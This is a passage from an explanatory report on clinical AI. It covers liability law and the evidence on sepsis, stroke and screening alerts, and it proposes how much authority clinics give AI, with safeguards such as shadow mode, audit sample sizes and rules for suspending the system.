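Several rules address the difficulty of proving these things about AI:

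- A court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- A court can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that it is likely.
- The maker remains liable for defects that arise from updates under its control.
- A contract can't remove the maker's liability to the injured person.

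The directive also prevents the maker from reducing its liability to the patient on the ground that someone else contributed to the harm. So if a defective AI gives wrong advice and the doctor carelessly follows it, the patient can still recover damages from the maker. In the Alabama case, by contrast, the license agreement protected the developer. But the patient must still prove a defect, and an AI that misses 13% of disease, the rate stated in its documents, may not be defective. The previous rules still apply to older products. In 2025 the European Commission dropped a companion proposal that would have made it easier to sue over carelessness involving AI.

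The directive does not apply in Britain. According to Mondaq, current British law mostly excludes standalone AI from strict product liability but covers AI built into a physical product, such as a smart fridge. The Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors, warned in June 2026 that clinicians could therefore be wholly liable for errors that began with an AI, such as advice to raise a patient's warfarin dose. eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors* reports that the society fears doctors will become a "liability sink" and proposes treating AI tools as products under the Consumer Protection Act 1987.

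A legal statement from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce in July suggests that existing negligence law will still apply. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) explains that courts would still use the Bolam test, under which a doctor isn't negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what she did. National Health Service trusts, which run hospitals, would also have a duty of care that they can't hand over to an AI supplier. A patient could therefore sue the trust without first working out whether the doctor or the software was at fault, though she would still have to show that her care was negligent.

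### Can reminders about responsibility improve diagnosis?

Lawyers often defend liability by arguing that it makes people careful. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (2026), Liu and Wu tested a version of this idea with 96 licensed hospital physicians on a Chinese online platform. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and reasoning, and could then revise their own diagnosis if the two differed.

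The groups differed in what they read about responsibility. One group read that the physician was fully responsible, and another that the physician and the AI's developers shared responsibility equally. A third got reminders about responsibility when the physician and the AI disagreed. The last column shows the average gap between physicians' confidence and their accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, so a lower number is better:

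| Group | Correct final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No responsibility statement | 59.2% | 0.15 |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% | 0.19 |
| Responsibility shared equally | 49.6% | 0.38 |
| Reminders at disagreements | 71.7% | 0.04 |

Telling physicians that they carried all the responsibility made no clear difference. Reminders given at disagreements raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7). Equal sharing of responsibility clearly worsened the match between confidence and accuracy. Accuracy was also lower, but that could be due to chance.

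Liu and Wu suggest that physicians who share responsibility may leave some of the thinking to the AI. This is only a possible explanation, because they didn't measure how responsible anyone felt, and it doesn't fully fit the results. The shared-responsibility group and the reminder group both had advice from the same model and revised their diagnoses more often than the other two groups, but only one of them clearly improved.

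The experiment had only 24 physicians in each of its four groups, and they knew which arrangement they were working under. No patient could be harmed, and nobody could sue. The paper describes simple randomization, which would produce equal groups only about once in 900 tries, so the platform may have assigned people differently. Liu and Wu filed their plan before collecting data but entered the trial in a clinical registry only afterward, and the journal advises readers to assess the trial's claims carefully.

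A reminder at each disagreement would be easy to add to automatic advice and wouldn't require a change in the law. But each reminder is another alert, and while physicians in the experiment saw at most ten, a clinician using a system like AI Consult might see that many in a morning.

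## Matching safeguards to the clinical setting

Six features of a setting should largely determine how much authority a clinic gives its AI:

| Feature | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Time available | When a patient can die within hours, the clinic can't wait for a doctor to feel doubt and ask |
| Reversibility | A clinic can cancel a wrong referral, but it can't take back a clot-dissolving drug |
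| Breadth of the task | A maker can measure the error rate for one disease on one kind of image, but not for every question a doctor might ask |
| Prevalence | The rarer the disease, the more of the alerts are false, and the more cleared cases an audit has to cover to find a miss |
| Presence of a competent human | An AI that replaces two trained readers has to match them, while an AI in a clinic without a specialist may only have to be better than no test |
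| Time until errors show | A wrong antibiotic may become obvious within days, but a missed cancer may take years |

Liu and Liu (2026), in *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care*, propose a similar test for AI that takes part in physical care, such as repositioning a patient. They argue that the AI must be competent, but that its authority should also depend on whether people can detect a failure, interrupt it, reverse or treat its effects, and limit the harm. The framework is untested, but it seems useful for prescriptions too. A patient given the wrong acne cream will probably notice the irritation and stop using it, whereas the wrong dose of apixaban may cause no symptoms until the patient bleeds.

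Detection matters because an autonomous system can repeat an error until someone finds it. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* calls the delay between an action and its discovery the relevant safety variable. If a faulty update makes 1% of a system's 200 daily decisions wrong, a clinic that notices after two days has 4 wrong decisions to correct, while one that notices after 90 days has 180.

### Time-critical care: sepsis alerts

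In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection damages its organs, and early treatment saves lives. On-request consultation is a poor fit because a doctor who doesn't suspect sepsis won't ask about it. An autonomous system that started treatment would also be a poor fit, because most sepsis alerts are false. Automatic advice is the best of the three designs for sepsis, provided alerts come early enough and staff respond to them.

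The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals adopted, shows how this can go wrong. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations and found an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63, far below what its developer had reported. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a random patient with the disease higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Other tests of the model found AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026).

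Part of the problem was that the model used antibiotic orders as a sign of sepsis, so some of its accuracy came from doctors who already suspected sepsis. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, an October 2026 comment, reports that the model's accuracy fell from 87% to 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% on data from before they ordered a blood culture. In 2023, staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts.

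Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, each of which had first tuned the model on its own past patients:

| Health system | AUC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
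| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. When it was right, it typically flagged patients 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. But if Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, and perhaps far fewer.

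Even the 60% figure excludes the 30% of sepsis patients at Michigan who met the criteria before the model could give a reliable score, which it can't do in the first hour without a blood count. If those patients are included, the model would have flagged only about 42% of all sepsis cases in time, though many of the early cases may have been obvious to the staff.

Alert fatigue is also a risk. Hospitals would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one that correctly predicted sepsis within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the rest were false. The study didn't test whether the model saves lives.

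The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), from Johns Hopkins, got much more attention from clinicians. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that clinicians evaluated 89% of the system's 31,591 alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those. In a 2022 study, patients with sepsis were less likely to die if a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. The company that sells the system puts the reduction at 18%, according to Healthcare Dive.

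However, every patient in that comparison had an alert, so it compares quick responses with slow ones rather than alerts with no alerts. Wards that respond quickly may also give better care in other ways. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (2026) has the same weakness. In that study, cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of patients whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours of an alert, and in 2.07% of the others. A patient whose heart stopped before anyone could respond may have counted among the others, which would make responding look more effective than it was.

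The FDA cleared the commercial version of TREWS on April 30, 2026 (*510(k) Premarket Notification*, 2026). Cleveland Clinic (2025) had already announced a wider rollout after a tenfold drop in false alerts and a 46% increase in the cases identified. These figures come from the hospital itself and don't cover patient outcomes.

Randomized trials give better evidence. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) describes a trial of 598 emergency patients with sepsis. An alert in the health record, plus an automatic message to a pharmacist, cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. Patients in the alert group also spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of the hospital, compared with 22.5 in the other group. In a Thai trial, a machine-learning alert raised the share of patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60.1%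 to 68.4%, although the median time fell by only four minutes.

The largest trial, SCREEN, tested an alert based on a simple rule rather than machine learning. The rule, the quick Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, uses breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state. Researchers first ran the alert in shadow mode on 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals, then switched it on in a random order, five wards at a time. Patient Safety Learning's *Electronic sepsis screening among patients admitted to hospital wards* (2024) and *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) report that, among 60,055 patients, deaths in the hospital within 90 days were significantly lower with the alert.

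The strongest evidence that sepsis alerts save lives comes from a rule that a nurse could apply by hand. A more accurate model might do better, but only if staff act on its alerts, and there is little evidence of how such models affect patients. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, found that only 3 of 11 studies of machine-learning alerts measured the effects of using them.

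The main remaining risks are ignored alerts and unnecessary antibiotics. Researchers have linked one earlier sepsis alert to more antibiotic use and more *Clostridium difficile*, a gut infection that antibiotics can trigger. A hospital should therefore set its own alert threshold, silence repeat alerts, have a nurse or pharmacist check the patient first, and track antibiotic use as well as deaths.

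### Time-critical care: stroke alerts and automatic calls for help

In some strokes, a clot blocks a large artery in the brain, and a specialist can pull the clot out through a catheter. This procedure, called thrombectomy, works better the sooner it starts. AI can look for the blockage on a scan and alert the stroke team, but a doctor still decides on treatment.

*Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*, a randomized trial that included 243 patients who had thrombectomy, found that the software led doctors to start the procedure 11 minutes sooner. *CATalyze-AI* (2026) had more mixed results when it compared the roughly 15 months before and after the software was introduced at two "tele-stroke" centers, where remote neurologists decide whether to transfer patients. The main outcome, the time from arrival to a transfer request, didn't clearly change.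 The time from arrival to the start of thrombectomy fell by about 31 minutes, but this was a before-and-after comparison of 265 patients, so other changes could have contributed.

The increase in England looks larger. *Life changing AI support helping stroke patients get a second chance* (NHS England, 2025) reports that the thrombectomy rate doubled from 2.3% to 4.6% at 26 hospitals that introduced AI. The rate also rose at hospitals without the software, from 1.6% to 2.6%, according to *NHS AI tool doubles life-saving thrombectomy rates for stroke patients* (Wilkinson, 2025). The same 62.5% rise would have brought the AI hospitals to about 3.7%, so the software could account for roughly 9 extra procedures per 1,000 stroke patients, rather than 23. Hospitals that adopted AI early may have been improving faster anyway.

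The main risk is that the AI misses a clot and the lack of an alert reassures the team, so a doctor should read every scan just as promptly when no alert appears.

*Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) describes a system that automatically activated a hospital's rapid response team when a patient seemed to be deteriorating. Mortality was lower with the system, though the study shows only an association. This kind of autonomy is fairly safe because the team examines the patient before treating them. A false alarm mostly takes up the team's time, though this could harm another patient who needs them.

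### High-volume screening

Screening suits autonomous systems better than most tasks because it is narrow and repetitive. An autonomous eye test is a good fit for patients who would otherwise go untested, including many people with diabetes. Where trained readers are available, as in breast screening, the trials so far support using AI to decide how many people read a scan, but not to clear women without a person reading the scan.

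*The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and Porter, 2025) proposes a compromise in which the AI decides a defined subset of cases alone and supports clinicians with the rest. After comparing its AI's scores with several years of later diagnoses, a breast screening program could start by letting the AI alone decide the scans it scores lowest.

The main remaining risk is a missed case that nobody discovers for years. A program should audit a random sample of the people its AI clears and check cancer or eye clinic records for late diagnoses. It also needs someone to contact patients who got no result or missed their referral appointment.

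### Primary care with few doctors

Primary care covers almost any complaint, so nobody can measure an AI's error rate on every kind of case. But a clinical officer or nurse is usually present and can examine the patient. Automatic advice like AI Consult's fits this setting best, and autonomous systems are suitable only for narrow tests such as reading eye photographs.

The main risks are that clinicians ignore good advice and that the record omits a crucial fact. Clinics can reduce the first risk by coaching clinicians and giving them feedback on unresolved alerts, as Penda did. They can reduce the second by requiring a few essential entries, such as vital signs and current drugs, before the AI gives a green light.

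Advice must also suit what the clinic can do. An alert to refer a child to a heart specialist helps little if the nearest one is a day's travel away and the family can't pay. A clinic should list its available drugs, tests and referral routes in the AI's instructions, and update the list when these change.

### Complex diagnosis in the hospital

On-request consultation suits a case like an unexplained fever, where the patient may have had dozens of tests and seen several specialists. Doctors usually have hours or days to think, so they can consult an AI and question its answer. An alert after every note would mostly interrupt them. But the hospital shouldn't rely only on doctors' sense of doubt to prompt a consultation.

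A hospital could also require a consultation at set points, such as when a patient hasn't improved after two days, returns within a week or moves to intensive care unexpectedly. Suppose such rules lead the doctor in the earlier error model to consult the AI in 70% of the cases she would get wrong on her own, up from 40%, and in 40% of the cases she would get right, up from 35%. Her error rate falls from 8.8% to 7.6%, close to the 7.2% with automatic advice, although she reads advice in only 4,300 of 10,000 cases.

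The main remaining risk is a persuasive wrong answer. The AI should get the full record but not the doctor's diagnosis, so its opinion is more independent. Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's may help the doctor catch errors, though the trials have produced mixed results on whether it improves her final decision. Before an irreversible treatment, a second specialist should review the case.

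### Repeat prescribing

Renewing a prescription is a narrower task than diagnosis, but the risks vary a lot by drug. For most drugs, the AI should prepare the renewal and a clinician should sign off. A clinic could later let the AI renew low-risk drugs for stable patients by itself. Renewing a drug that needs blood tests, such as apixaban, should require a recent result in the record, whether the AI or a clinician approves it.

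Utah may soon write such distinctions into law. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft that the state posted on November 24 for its 2027 legislative session. It has three classes:

- An assistive system takes no clinical action without a licensed provider's decision.
- A directive system follows an approved protocol and acts first, and a provider reviews the action afterward.
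- An integrated autonomous system makes diagnoses, treats patients or writes prescriptions with no meaningful review.

Under the draft, meaningful review requires a provider to evaluate the specific output for the specific patient before the patient receives it. Renewals that physicians check only after release would therefore not qualify. The state says the draft could still change.

The main remaining risk is that the AI is missing a fact about the patient, such as failing kidneys or a drug prescribed at another hospital, so auditors need patients' full medical records.

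### Before launch: shadow mode and a written scope

A clinic should first run the AI in shadow mode on its own patients. Staff then compare its output with the eventual diagnoses, choose a threshold for alerts and count how many each clinician would have received.

How long this takes depends on how many sick patients the clinic sees. With 100 sepsis cases, a measured sensitivity of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. If 1.8% of patients have sepsis, as in the MetroHealth analysis, a hospital must see about 5,600 patients to find 100 cases. MetroHealth would see that many in about three weeks, but a hospital with 30 patients a day would need six months.

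Shadow mode can't show how clinicians will respond to the AI. After launch, a hospital can therefore switch the AI on ward by ward in random order, as SCREEN did, and compare patients with and without it.

The clinic should also write down what the AI may do and why that is safe enough, using the "automation scope of practice" and "autonomy safety case" that Liu and Liu propose. For software that orders urine cultures without sign-off, the two documents might include:

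| Document | Item | Hypothetical entry |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of practice | Patients | Adults with urinary symptoms who aren't pregnant |
| Scope of practice | Required inputs | Symptoms, today's temperature and a current drug list |
| Scope of practice | Permitted action | Order one urine culture; no prescriptions |
| Scope of practice | Deferral | Send patients with fever or missing data to the doctor on duty |
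| Safety case | Evidence | Results from shadow mode and from audits at this clinic |
| Safety case | Remaining risk | A patient doesn't mention a symptom that would have led to deferral |
| Safety case | Person responsible | A named doctor who can switch the system off |

Under these rules, the woman with the infection would go straight to a doctor because of her fever. Liu and Liu also call for controls on interacting systems. If one AI drafts a prescription and another checks it against the same incomplete drug list, both will miss the warfarin.

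Deferral rules should rely on facts that staff can check, such as a fever or a missing test, not only on the AI's stated confidence. Each deferred case needs a named recipient and a deadline. The message should make clear that deferral doesn't mean the patient is healthy, since clinicians in the experiment by Jabbour's group missed more treatments when the AI deferred.

### How many cases an audit needs

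A run of cases without errors is less reassuring than it sounds. If a serious error occurs in a share *p* of cases, the chance of finding none in *n* randomly chosen cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*. So when reviewers find no errors in *n* cases, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*:

| Cases reviewed without a serious error | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Errors per 10,000 cases at that rate |
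|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 120 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

The first stage of Utah's Doctronic pilot requires 250 reviews for each group of drugs. Even if physicians found no errors in those 250, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 1,000 cases, physicians would need to review about 3,000. If the service handled 1,000 renewals a month and physicians read 10% of them, this would take two and a half years.

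The calculation assumes that reviewers recognize every serious error. If they notice only half, they need to review twice as many cases. They also have to restart the count after a major update, because the earlier reviews were of a different system.

For screening, auditors should sample the cases the AI has cleared. In the earlier eye-test example, 128 of the 8,291 people the AI cleared had the disease, so about 200 reviews would give a 95% chance of finding at least one missed case. The chest X-ray software would need between about 760 and 1,800 reviews for the same chance. Detecting a decline takes more reviews. If the eye test's sensitivity fell from 87.2% to 80%, auditors would need about 1,500 for an 80% chance of detecting the change.

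A small clinic can't do this alone, but 30 clinics that use the same version could each review 100 cases and combine the results. They should also review suspicious cases, such as those of patients who return soon after a negative result. Reviewing these cases may reveal faults sooner, but the cases aren't a random sample, so the clinics must leave them out of the error rate.

### Monitoring, and when to reduce authority

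*Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (Dinc and Ardic, 2026) describes monitoring at three levels. During each visit, the software checks for missing or inconsistent data. Across the clinic, staff track the number of alerts, any unusual actions and how often clinicians override alerts. Over the longer term, they look for declining accuracy and for differences between groups of patients.

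For an advisory system, staff should also measure how often clinicians accept its advice and have a clinician judge a random sample of overrides. If most overrides were justified, the clinic should improve or remove the alerts. If most were mistakes, clinicians may need coaching or fewer alerts. The clinic should also check a sample of accepted advice, because a very low override rate may indicate automation bias.

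A clinic should decide in advance what will make it reduce the AI's authority. Following Liu and Liu's proposal, it might use rules like these:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The feed of laboratory results breaks | Withhold actions that need those results |
| The maker updates the model, or the clinic replaces its cameras | Return to shadow mode or sign-off until new tests are complete |
| The share of patients flagged moves outside its usual range | Have clinicians check every case until someone finds the cause |
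| The AI causes serious harm or misses a hard stop | Suspend it and review similar recent cases |

A clinic that suspends an AI after a set number of errors needs to choose that number carefully. Suppose it accepts one moderate error per 1,000 cases and audits 1,000 cases. If it suspends the AI after two errors, it has a 26% chance of suspending a system that meets the standard. Waiting for four errors lowers that chance to 2%, but the clinic then has a 27% chance of missing a fivefold rise in the error rate. A single severe injury should still trigger an immediate review.

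Suspending the system works only if people can take over. At three minutes each, 200 renewals a day would take physicians 10 hours. A clinic that no longer sets aside those hours will be under pressure to keep a faulty system running, so it should keep some clinicians in practice at handling renewals and periodically test the switch back to physician sign-off.

The same caution applies when a clinic expands the AI's authority. The AMA's framework requires evidence before agentic AI is given clinical authority, according to Bruce's *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence* (2026). A good record with cholesterol pills, for example, is weak evidence that the AI will do well with blood thinners.

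### The five settings compared

The evidence for the designs in the table varies widely in quality. The safeguards are based mostly on judgment and arithmetic, because few trials have compared clinics that use a particular audit or suspension rule with clinics that don't.

| Setting | Design that fits | Main remaining risk | Most important safeguards | Basis for the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
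| Time-critical hospital care | Automatic advice; automatic calls for a human team | Ignored alerts and overtreatment | Local threshold, silenced repeats, a named responder | Randomized trials of sepsis and stroke alerts; weaker evidence for automatic calls |
| High-volume screening | Autonomous where no reader is available; otherwise AI with at least one reader | Misses that stay hidden for years | Random audit of cleared cases, follow-up of referrals and missing results | Accuracy studies and randomized trials; judgment for clearing breast scans without a reader |
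| Primary care with few doctors | Automatic advice; autonomous systems for narrow tests | Ignored advice and missing facts | Coaching, required entries, review of overrides | Randomized trials showing better-rated care, but no clear change in treatment failure |
| Complex diagnosis in the hospital | On-request consultation, plus required consultations at set points | Persuasive wrong answers | Full record, independent AI opinion, second specialist before irreversible treatment | Randomized trials with written cases; judgment for the set points |
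| Repeat prescribing | Sign-off first; autonomous renewal only for low-risk drugs | Facts missing from the AI's record | Recent test results, limited drug list, audits against full records | Mostly judgment and early pilot data |
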